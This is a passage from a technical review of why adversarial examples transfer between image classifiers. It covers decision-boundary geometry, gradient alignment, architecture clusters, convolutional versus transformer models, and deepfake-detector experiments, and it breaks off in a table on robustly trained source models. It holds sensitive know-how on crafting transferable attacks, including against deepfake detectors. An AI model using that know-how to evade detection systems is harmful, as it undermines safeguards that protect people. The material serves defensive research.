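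Other critics object to the philosophical claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but argues that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle about what a mental representation represents. If an internal value is high for every dog and also for some things that fool the network, it might represent only dogs, or anything in either group. Correlations between two networks' responses cannot show which of these the value represents.

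The hypothesis is also limited as an explanation of transfer because all these similarity scores come from unaltered images and text. They do not show how two networks respond to a perturbation that makes an image unlike any in the collection. Huh and colleagues found that strong vision models resembled one another across training methods, but Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. The two groups studied different networks, so the results do not contradict each other. Still, two networks can agree about which photographs are alike and fail under different perturbations.

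## The view that transfer needs no shared bias

Some researchers explain transfer without a shared inductive bias. If each model is vulnerable in many directions, two models may share some of those directions even if they learned in different ways. Others attribute transfer rates to the images and models that experimenters choose. Under either account, the fact that two models both have adversarial examples doesn't by itself explain transfer, because they can fail under different perturbations.

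### Overlapping subspaces and close boundaries

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* set out the geometric account. Two models would rarely share adversarial examples if each model's lay along a single line leading away from an image, but overlap is more likely if they fill a region with many dimensions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues therefore counted how many perturbations at right angles to one another fool a model on the same image.

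Moving along the gradient of the loss raises the loss fastest, but directions that point only partly along the gradient also raise it. Suppose a perturbation needs at least a fraction α of the largest possible rise to fool the model. The number of suitable directions at right angles to one another is then

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where d is the number of inputs and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If an attack along the gradient is five times as strong as it needs to be, α is 1/5 and there are 25 such directions.

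On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled a fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random perturbations within the space spanned by the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the source model, and only 2.24 of them transferred to the other.

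These counts depend heavily on the budget, since under the formula the number of directions grows with its square. An L2 change of 5 amounts to about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. All 44 directions partly align with the same gradient, so they are not 44 separate flaws. Two models will share many of these directions if their gradients point roughly the same way, but that similarity between gradients still needs explaining.

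In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured such regions without a linear approximation. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one at right angles to the first direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between these too. Large vulnerable regions therefore also exist for photographs. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture did, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine where the boundary lies.

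Tramèr and colleagues also compared the boundaries of different models, using logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. For each pair, they moved from an image in a fixed direction until each model changed its prediction, and recorded the gap between the two distances. The directions pointed toward an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random input. For most pairs and directions, the gap was smaller than the distance from the image to the source model's boundary. The main exception was attacks made on the support vector machine.

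For two neural networks, the source model's boundary was an average of 1.64 away from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of length 5 will usually cross both. The small gap explains why large perturbations transfer, but not why the boundaries are so close.

### A guarantee of transfer and a case without it

For some simple models, the data can explain why adversarial examples transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a perturbation without using any model. They computed the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, then shifted each image by a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The digits remained easy to read, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

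| Model | Unaltered images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

They proved that the shift fools a model with non-zero probability under two conditions. The model's final weights must align well enough with the difference between the class averages, measured in the model's internal features. Those features must also largely preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition and was also the hardest to fool.

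Linear and quadratic models without this alignment had low accuracy on the task, so any two accurate ones share a weakness regardless of how they were trained. Vardi and colleagues derived a perturbation for two-layer networks that points in the same direction when the classes are balanced, but their proof relies on gradient descent. The result here depends instead on limiting the models to linear and quadratic ones, since a more flexible classifier could label every digit correctly without using the class averages.

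A second experiment removed transfer by changing the data. A quadratic model can use products of pixels as well as weighted sums. On the original 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels identifies the class perfectly, which no weighted sum of them does.

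Both models were still easy to fool after training on the new images, but their adversarial examples no longer transferred. The linear model did not use the two pixels, while reversing the sign of their product fooled the quadratic one. Two accurate, fragile models trained on the same data can therefore have different weaknesses. In this case, transfer disappeared because the learners' inductive biases allowed them to use different patterns.

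### Attacks that leave the surface of the data

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, start from the shape of the data. Most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a photograph. Chen and Liu treat natural images as points on a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their manifold attack model, a classifier for two classes is a product,

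f(x) = b(x) · φ(x), where φ(x) = (r − D(x)) / (r + D(x))

and the sign of f gives the class. The sign of b depends on which class's part of the surface is nearer to x. D(x) is the distance from x to the surface as the model has learned it. On the surface φ is 1, so b decides the answer. Beyond a distance r, φ is negative and the answer flips. If r is 1, for example, a point at a distance of 2 has a φ of −1/3.

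Chen and Liu prove that if two models share the same φ, adversarial examples made on one transfer to the other, provided the original image lies in a region whose class the source model has learned. The perturbation budget is too small to carry the image closer to the other class, so b keeps its sign in both models. The source model's answer can therefore change only if φ becomes negative, and because the models share φ, it is negative in the receiving model too. The result holds even if the source model has learned the wrong class for the image, which would explain why inaccurate source models can produce examples that transfer.

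Curvature affects whether these adversarial examples exist. An attacker moves straight away from the surface, but if the surface bends sharply, that path may soon approach another part of it. For instance, someone walking from the edge of a circle through its centre gets closer to the far edge after passing the centre. Chen and Liu prove that every image has an adversarial example if r is below a threshold set by the shape of the surface. Sharp bends lower that threshold, which Chen and Liu suggest helps explain why transfer attacks often fail.

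The proof of transfer, however, assumes that both models have learned the same surface and reverse their answers at the same distance from it. When Chen and Liu instead let each model's φ depend on the regions that model had learned, they proved that some adversarial examples do not transfer. Their only experiment used a two-layer network and points on a flat plane in three dimensions. The network's score fell as points moved away from the plane, but the theorem requires the score to change sign. The theory therefore assumes a shared φ instead of a shared boundary, and does not explain why separate models would learn the same φ.

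### Vulnerability in high dimensions

Other proofs rely on the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes of points, each spread evenly over one of two spheres with the same centre. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1 and 1.3 and notes that trained networks make very few errors on these data.

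If a model mislabels 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the errors are farthest from the other points when they form a round cap. A typical coordinate on this sphere is only about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size, and a cap covering 1% of the surface begins where one coordinate reaches about 0.10. At least half of the sphere is therefore within roughly 0.10 of an error, while two random points are usually about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the 0.10 to only about 0.14.

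Gilmer and colleagues conclude that for these data, the only defence against small perturbations is to make far fewer errors. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre makes none, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres. The errors must therefore have some cause other than high dimension, which makes even a few of them dangerous.

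The argument also does not predict transfer. If two models each mislabel an unrelated 1% of the sphere, a point moved into one model's error region has only about a 1% chance of being in the other's. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* says that this geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, do prove that classifiers share perturbations. They assume that a generator turns d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image, and that changing those numbers by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, and no class is too common. The share of images on which a single perturbation of length η or less changes both answers is then at least

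1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²) − 2δ

If η is 2L and the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, this share is 73%. When d is large and the generator is smooth, 2L is small compared with the length of a typical image. The theorem is the clearest case of a shared weakness that needs no shared bias, because it assumes nothing about how the classifiers learned.

But the result shows only that a shared perturbation exists. An attacker who knows only the source model may find a different one. The shared perturbation may also change the image's true class. Fawzi and colleagues accept that their limits on robustness would apply to human vision too. They infer that if people resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

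The perturbation sizes in the theory do not match those in real attacks either. For a single CIFAR-10 classifier, the theory guarantees that perturbations of at most 10% of an image's length will change the answer on a quarter of the images. Ordinary networks failed on the same share of images with perturbations of about 0.02%, more than 400 times smaller.

Networks can have adversarial examples before any training. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for randomly weighted ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues proved it for two-layer networks in general, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to many kinds of deeper networks. Montanari and Wu studied random networks with other activation functions, and *Most Convolutional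 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns convolutional networks.

Random ReLU networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear over a fairly large region around an input. For example, suppose a linear model has random weights of typical size 1/55, and its input has 3,072 values of typical size 1, so the input's length is about 55. The score and the length of its gradient are then both around 1. Changing the input by a length of about 1, less than 2% of the input's length, is typically enough to reverse the score's sign.

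The same change would shift the score of a second random classifier by only about 0.02, because the two classifiers' weights are almost at right angles. For random networks in general, reversing the signs of the final-layer weights gives an equally likely network with the opposite gradient. An attack that raises one network's score for a class is therefore as likely to lower another's score for that class as to raise it. These networks can have the same architecture, and so the same bias before training, but they have not learned a common task. The proofs explain why adversarial examples exist, but not why they transfer.

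### Transfer one example at a time

Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that researchers should study transfer one example at a time. An adversarial example transfers if the original and altered images lie on opposite sides of one of the receiving model's decision boundaries. This is true or false for each example, so a transfer rate depends on which images the researchers test.

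One experiment tested 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST images on 100 convolutional networks that differed from the source model only in their random initialization. On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks. Examples made from the same image had similar rates, with an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all the examples. On CIFAR-10, the average rate was 36%, and the standard deviation was 0.19 on average for examples from the same image and 0.45 across all the examples.

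Different test images could give a very different result. The attack also stopped very close to the source model's boundary, which partly explains the low transfer rate on MNIST. But if each network placed its boundaries independently and in the same way around every digit, all digits would have similar transfer rates. Instead, examples made from a few digits fooled most of the networks, while those made from many others fooled almost none, so the networks must have shared a tendency to place boundaries near the same digits.

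Katzir and Elovici also made matching sets of examples on two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random initialization. The untargeted outcomes agreed 80% of the time, but agreement fell to 27% after they excluded examples that had never transferred from either source. This removed only cases of agreement, so the lower figure exaggerates how much the source model matters. They conclude that attackers who cannot risk a failed attempt should not rely on transfer. That may be right, but a common cause can make transfer more likely without making each outcome predictable.

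### Fragile models and aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, break transfer down into quantities that researchers can measure. Let gₛ and gᵣ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the input in the source and receiving models. With an L2 budget of ε, the best attack on a linear approximation of the source model moves the input by ε in the direction of gₛ. This raises the receiving model's loss by about

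ε · S · R, where S = ‖gᵣ‖ and R = (gₛ·gᵣ) / (‖gₛ‖ ‖gᵣ‖)

S measures how sensitive the receiving model is to its input and does not depend on the source model. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. A direct attack on the receiving model would raise its loss by εS, so R is the share of that increase that transfers. If a direct attack would raise the loss by 4 and R is 0.3, the transferred attack raises it by 1.2.

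A third quantity, V, is the variance of the source model's loss at a given input when researchers retrain the model on different samples of data:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here ℓ is the loss and E is the average over training samples. If V is large, the attack may exploit a peak in the loss that exists only because of one sample, and other models are unlikely to have the same peak.

To test these ideas, Demontis and colleagues trained source and receiving models on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s. They used support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), each in a simpler and a more complex version. For each type of model they could attack directly, the simpler version had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool.

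Simpler source models also had lower V and produced examples that transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Chang and colleagues found a similar tendency when they smoothed image networks. When gradients were better aligned, transferred attacks came closer to matching the success of a direct attack. The main results also held for Android malware detection, where the attacker could only add features to a program. However, S and V are comparable only between models of the same type. For example, the more complex logistic regression had the largest input gradients of all the models but was not the easiest to fool.

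Of the three quantities, S best supports the view that transfer can occur without a common cause, because a sufficiently fragile receiving model might fail under almost any change. Random forests seem to be an example. When Katzir and Elovici tested their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, the average success rate was 74%, compared with only 8% on networks of the same design as the source. The correlation between the two rates across examples was only 0.24. If transfer always reflected similarity, the forests would have to resemble the source network more than networks of the same design did.

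Demontis and colleagues found a simpler explanation by inspecting the trees in their forests. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Many other disturbances would have done the same. On the malware data, where the attack altered only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

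If two neural networks' gradients were unrelated, a perturbation made on one would affect the other about as much as random noise of the same length. But when Szegedy and colleagues used larger perturbations, even networks trained on separate halves of MNIST shared far more errors than noise could explain, so their gradients were probably aligned well beyond chance. High dimension and fragility can amplify the effect of that alignment, but the alignment must come from something the networks share, such as similar data or a similar way of learning from it.

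## Experiments that vary the learner or the data

Two networks in a transfer experiment usually have the same training data, a similar training procedure and a similar design, so transfer between them fits all four explanations. The explanations make different predictions when only the learner or only the data changes.

| Explanation of transfer | Transfer with the same data but different learners | Transfer with the same learner but different data |
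|---|---|---|
| Shared bias toward simple functions | High between learners with the same bias, lower otherwise | Lower if the simplest useful patterns change |
| Shared brittle patterns in the data | High between all learners that can use the patterns | Lower if the patterns change |
| Similar arrangement of internal features | High only if the arrangement stays similar | High only if the arrangement stays similar |
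| No common cause | Depends on the attack and on how fragile the receiving model is | Depends on the attack and on how fragile the receiving model is |

The first two explanations make similar predictions for new data, because what a learner biased toward simple functions learns still depends on the patterns in the data. Experiments that vary the learner distinguish the two explanations better.

### Sixty-nine classifiers trained on ImageNet

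Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet networks. To limit the influence of accuracy, they chose only networks that classify 79% to 83% of test images correctly. They left out any that had used extra training data or had learned from another network's outputs. They attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 and tried the results on the others. Their similarity score for networks A and B is

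SAT(A, B) = log max{ s, 100 · (t_AB + t_BA) / 2 }

Here t_AB is the transfer rate from A to B, measured on images that both networks normally classify correctly, and s is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If t_AB is 20% and t_BA is 10%, the score is log 15, or about 2.7. Two identical networks and a perfect attack would give log 100, or about 4.6.

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 design choices, such as its activation function, and fitted a statistical model to predict a pair's score from the choices on which the two networks differ. They then scrambled one choice at a time to see how much the predictions depended on it. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer, or one that mixes patches using fully connected layers) mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as normalization, activation or attention.

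They also had a clustering algorithm sort the networks into ten groups with high scores within each group.

| Cluster | Typical members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Networks that cut the image into 16 by 16 patches | DeiT-S, ViT-S, gMLP-S |
| 2 | Networks that start from 4 by 4 patches | Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T |
| 3 | Transformers, many of them partly convolutional | PiT-S, XCiT-M24 |
| 4 | Convolutional networks with some attention | HaloNet-50, BoTNet-26 |
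| 5 | More convolutional networks with attention | SE-BoTNet-33, GC-ResNet-50 |
| 6 | ResNets and close relatives | ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 |
| 7 | Networks designed by automated search | EfficientNet-B2, MixNet-XL |
| 8 | Convolutional networks of varied design | NFNet-L0, ResNeSt-50 |
| 9 | A mixed group | ViT-B with 32 by 32 patches, RegNetX-320 |
| 10 | Convolutional networks, mostly of the CSP design | CSPResNet-50, CSPDarkNet-53 |

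Whether a model uses convolution or attention does not fully determine its cluster. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional but clusters with the transformer Swin-T, which has the same patch size, normalization and activation function. gMLP-S clusters with the standard vision transformers even though it has no attention layers.

For two architectures, Hwang and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in their training. The table gives the average score, with the corresponding transfer rate in brackets.

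| What differed | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average across all 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture creates more diversity than training does. The figures support this only weakly, because many of the 69 networks were also trained differently, which may explain some of the drop to 15%. The table does show that changing the training method more than halved transfer between networks of identical design. But this comparison does not fully isolate the training method, because a few of the ResNet-50s had also learned from about a billion unlabelled images.

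These networks were all trained on ImageNet, yet most attacks failed to transfer between them, which counts against the view that shared data are enough for transfer. The result is less useful for deciding whether transfer depends on a shared bias or a shared internal arrangement, because changing the architecture changes both. Klause and Bunzel found that convolutional networks were less alike internally when their numbers of layers differed more, and that DenseNets were unlike all the others.

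### Between convolutional networks and transformers

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured transfer in both directions between vision transformers (ViT), ordinary ResNets, and BiT models. BiT models are ResNet-based convolutional networks that, like the transformers in this study, were first trained on a much larger image collection. For each pair of models, Mahmood et al. tried three attacks and kept the highest transfer rate. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, in percent, for a perturbation budget of about 16/255.

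| Source | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-152 | BiT-R152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 40.1 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8 | 86.7 | 24.4 |
| BiT-R50 | 8.4 | 18.7 | 24.9 |

Adversarial examples transfer well among the transformers and among the ResNets, but much less between the two groups. Neither convolution nor pretraining data can explain this pattern alone. BiT models are convolutional, like the ResNets, but examples made on the smaller BiT model rarely fooled ResNet-152. BiT models share their pretraining data with the transformers, but their examples transferred to the transformers even less.

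On CIFAR-10, pretraining seems to matter more than whether a model is convolutional. Examples made on the transformer ViT-B/32 fooled the two BiT models about 61% of the time and two ordinary ResNets about 19% of the time. All four target models are convolutional, so that can't explain the difference. Pretraining might, but the BiT models were also more accurate than the ResNets.

Transfer also depends on which model is the source and which is the target. Adversarial examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-152 in 40.1% of cases, while those made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 in only 18.8%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same asymmetry between ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network Inception-v3 for every attack tested. Gradient alignment cannot cause this asymmetry, because the angle between two models' gradients is the same in both directions. The SAT score averages the two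 directions, so it hides the asymmetry.

These rates depend heavily on the attack. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, suspected that the usual attacks were poorly suited to transformers. A transformer updates a summary of the image, called the class token, in a series of blocks, and only the final version reaches the classifier. An ordinary attack therefore does not directly target the earlier versions. Naseer and colleagues applied the classifier to the token after every block and attacked all the resulting predictions together. Because the early tokens predict the class poorly, the researchers also trained a small module for each block to improve its predictions, keeping the original network frozen.

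The table gives the percentage of images on which attacks made on the transformer DeiT-B changed the receiving model's answer. The DIM attack randomly resizes and pads the image at each step.

| Attack on DeiT-B | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.6 | 30.2 | 34.1 |
| DIM | 59.1 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| DIM on every block | 78.4 | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| DIM on every block, with extra modules | 84.9 | 89.2 | 78.9 |

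With the strongest attack, examples from a transformer fooled two convolutional networks more often than they fooled another transformer. The advantage of a shared architecture had already disappeared in the third row, before Naseer and colleagues added the extra modules. A convolutional bias from the convolutional layer in those modules therefore does not explain why it disappeared.

Transfer in the other direction stayed low in their tests, where DIM examples made on the convolutional network VGG-19 fooled ViT-L only 16.9% of the time. Later attacks transfer better in this direction too. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, about twelve times as often as examples from the plain ten-step attack. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, likewise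 report that PGD transfers poorly between the two types of network, while an attack that averages gradients over progressively brighter copies of the image transfers well.

Mahmood and colleagues showed in another way that models can share weaknesses even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Their attack combined the gradients of a transformer and a BiT model to fool both at once. It succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet against a system that picks one of the two models at random, so it must have fooled both on at least 83% of the images. Perturbations that work on both architectures are common, but an attack on one network is not designed to find them.

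Recent results still show a difference between architectures. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, examples transferred between transformers 91.1% to 93.4% of the time and between convolutional networks 72% to 82.4% of the time. But some of the low transfer rates reported in 2021 were due as much to the attacks used as to the models.

### Convolution and fine image detail

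To find out what a particular bias does, it helps to change only that bias. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, did this for convolution. They wanted to explain why adversarial perturbations often consist of fine, rapidly varying detail, known as high spatial frequencies. (Spectral bias concerns a different kind of frequency.)

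They started from a theorem about linear networks with L layers. Such a network computes β·x, where β is the combined effect of all its weights. If the layers are fully connected, gradient descent favours a β with a small L2 norm, whatever the depth. If they are convolutional, with filters as large as the image, it favours a small value of

‖β̂‖ with exponent 2/L

where β̂ is the frequency spectrum of β. As L grows, this measure increasingly rewards concentrating β in a few frequencies. The theorem does not determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

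Practical networks use small filters, and Caro and colleagues argue that these favour high frequencies. They base this on the Fourier uncertainty principle, which holds that a pattern confined to a small region cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. For example, averaging three neighbouring pixels reduces a ripple that alternates at every pixel only to a third of its strength, whereas averaging nine reduces it to a ninth. Caro and colleagues proved for linear networks that smaller filters put more of β's energy into high frequencies.

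The experiments compared networks with full-size filters, networks with small filters, and "locally connected" networks, which have locality but no weight sharing. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, the perturbations for small-filter convolutional networks contained the highest frequencies. Locality alone did not have this effect. The pattern was different on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain little useful fine detail, so the effect of the bias evidently depends on the data.

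Caro and colleagues also tested which patterns the networks tend to learn. They added a faint signal for each class to the CIFAR-10 images, at low, medium or high frequencies, in both the training and test sets. The table gives test accuracy in percent for linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size filters | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
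| Small filters | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |

All three networks are linear and had the same data, but only the one with small shared filters made much use of the two finer signals. This is direct evidence that architecture affects which of the available patterns a network learns. The account of transfer based on shared data requires something to select among those patterns, and in this experiment the network's architecture does so.

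The same pattern appeared in networks trained on ImageNet, where perturbations for convolutional networks had the highest frequencies, those for vision transformers had lower ones, and those for hybrids fell in between. Among the transformers, larger patches went with lower frequencies. However, an earlier version of the study, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), notes that removing convolution reduced the high-frequency bias without making networks harder to attack overall.

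Caro and colleagues did not measure transfer, but their results suggest a reason for the asymmetry between the two types of network. Every network in the hidden-signal test used the coarse signal, and only one used the fine signals. If real networks behave similarly, an attack on a transformer would mostly alter coarse patterns that convolutional networks also use, while much of the change made by an attack on a convolutional network would be to fine detail that a transformer does not use.

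A result from Hwang and colleagues seems to conflict with this explanation. They repeated their comparison of eight networks with an attack limited to low frequencies, and the similarity scores were highly correlated with those from ordinary PGD. If fine detail were the main thing separating the architectures, removing it from the attack should have changed which pairs looked similar. But the scores could stay correlated even if transfer rose overall, so the test does not rule the explanation out.

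### Perturbations learned from paintings

Some attacks train a second network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. Wang and colleagues describe one that Naseer and colleagues published in 2019. Its generator is trained on images from an unrelated source, such as paintings or cartoons, yet its perturbations fool ImageNet classifiers when added to ImageNet photographs. At first sight this seems to refute the view that transfer comes from shared data, since paintings have little in common with those photographs.

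The models in this design have more in common than they appear to. The generator learns which changes are effective from a classifier that has already been trained, because its training signal depends on that classifier's outputs for each image before and after the change. If the classifier learned from ImageNet, the generator uses the paintings only to learn how to disturb ImageNet features, and the source and receiving models still have the same training data.

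Like universal perturbations, the attack does show that a perturbation need not depend closely on the image it is added to. To test the role of data, an experimenter would have to change the classifiers' training data.

### Separating architecture, pretraining and training data

Most of these comparisons changed several things at once. The transformers in Mahmood and colleagues' study were trained on far more images than the ResNets, and Hwang and colleagues had to use networks as others had trained them. When adversarial examples fail to transfer from a ResNet to a transformer, the cause could be attention, the larger dataset or the training procedure.

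Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied three of these factors separately. A deepfake detector classifies an image of a face as real or fake. The researchers built 60 detectors from every combination of

- six backbones (the main body of the network), three convolutional and three transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
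- five sets of fake images, four with one kind of manipulation each, such as face swapping, and one with all four.

They then altered 2,000 fake images to make each detector in turn classify them as real, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors.

The experiments used two attacks. AutoAttack runs a series of standard attacks on the source model. CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisy, and it pushes the detector's score some way past the decision threshold. The average transfer rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

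Mamede and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor by holding the others fixed. For example, they compared pairs of detectors that had the same backbone with pairs that did not, among pairs whose pretraining and training data otherwise matched. The table gives the average increase in the transfer rate, in percentage points, when the source and receiving models shared each factor.

| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
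|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All the effects were positive, which counts against the idea that transfer needs no common cause. If transfer depended only on the attack and the receiving model's fragility, the source model's resemblance to the receiving one would make no difference. Which factors mattered most depended on the attack. The backbone had by far the largest effect with AutoAttack, and training data hardly mattered, but with CW-EOT both pretraining and training data mattered more than the backbone.

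Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity. Detectors with the same backbone may respond alike to small changes to an image, while detectors trained on the same data may have learned the same brittle cues. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or internal features, so this is a guess, but a plausible one, because a perturbation that has to work despite rotation and noise cannot rely on fine details of one network's decision boundary. Their explanation also suggests that some of the disagreement between the bias and data accounts comes from researchers' choice of attack.

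The backbone's effect may come partly from inherited weights. Two detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining presumably started from the same pretrained network, and Gupta and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned from one starting point remained nearly identical internally. Pretraining also combines two factors, since ImageNet and face recognition differ in both their images and their task. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much a different random start would have changed the results.

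Overlap in the training data did not always lead to more transfer. The training data for the detectors trained on all four manipulations included every kind of fake used to train the face-editing detectors, yet CW-EOT examples transferred between these two groups only 13% to 14% of the time. The rates were 24% or more between the all-manipulation detectors and those trained on the other three kinds. A detector may rely on other patterns even when its training data contains a given pattern.

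The study also estimated the worst case for each detector by counting an image as vulnerable if an example made on any permitted source would fool it. CW-EOT succeeded on 62.6% of the images, even when the study excluded sources that had the receiving detector's backbone or had trained on all of its fakes. A rate this high could occur without a weakness common to all detectors. Most detectors had 30 permitted sources, and if each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 79% of the images. The permitted sources could also share the receiving detector's pretraining, which was the most important factor for this attack.

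### Mistakes on ordinary images

If separate networks generalize in the same way, they should also make the same mistakes on images that nobody has altered. Raw agreement exaggerates this. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images even if their errors are unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

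If the two networks agree in this sense on 84% of images, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues cite Meding and colleagues, who found that recent image networks make highly similar predictions. In their own experiments, an ensemble that averaged the outputs of five of the 69 classifiers, each from a different cluster, made 14.1% fewer errors than its members did on average. If five networks with error rates of 20% made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be wrong on only about 6% of images, a reduction of about 70%. Networks of quite different design must therefore share most of their errors. Some of the misclassified images may have wrong labels or show several objects, and the networks' agreement on those images reveals little about their biases.

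Networks that share adversarial weaknesses also tend to misclassify the same ordinary images, but the correlation is weak. Combining five networks from a single cluster still reduced errors by 12.6%, not much less than combining five from different clusters. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between a pair's SAT score and the benefit of combining the two networks was −0.32, so the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that benefit.

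## Tests on robustly trained models and on people

Adversarial training changes a learner's bias more cleanly than a switch of architecture does. It keeps the photographs, the labels and the network design, and adds one requirement, that the network's answer should stay correct everywhere within the perturbation budget. Where ordinary training minimizes the average loss, adversarial training minimizes the average of

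max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The assumption that small changes to a photograph do not change its true class comes from the researcher rather than from the labelled photographs, so it counts as an inductive bias. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) proposed using robust training to impose a chosen preference on the features that networks learn.

If transfer comes from shared biases, adding the same strong bias to a convolutional network and a transformer should make them more alike and increase transfer between them. If transfer reflects only fragility, robust training should reduce it. Under the data account, robust training could also increase transfer, because it discourages non-robust features and leaves fewer patterns for networks to learn. If two networks each use 50 features drawn at random, shrinking the pool from 1,000 to 100 raises the average number they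 share from 2.5 to 25.

### Slightly robust source models

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, attacked ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with robustness budgets from 0 to 5 in L2 distance. They took one image from each of 1,000 classes, gave it a random target class, and ran 300 steps of a targeted attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each receiving model assigned to the target class.

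| Training budget of source | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0 | 77.9 | 39.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
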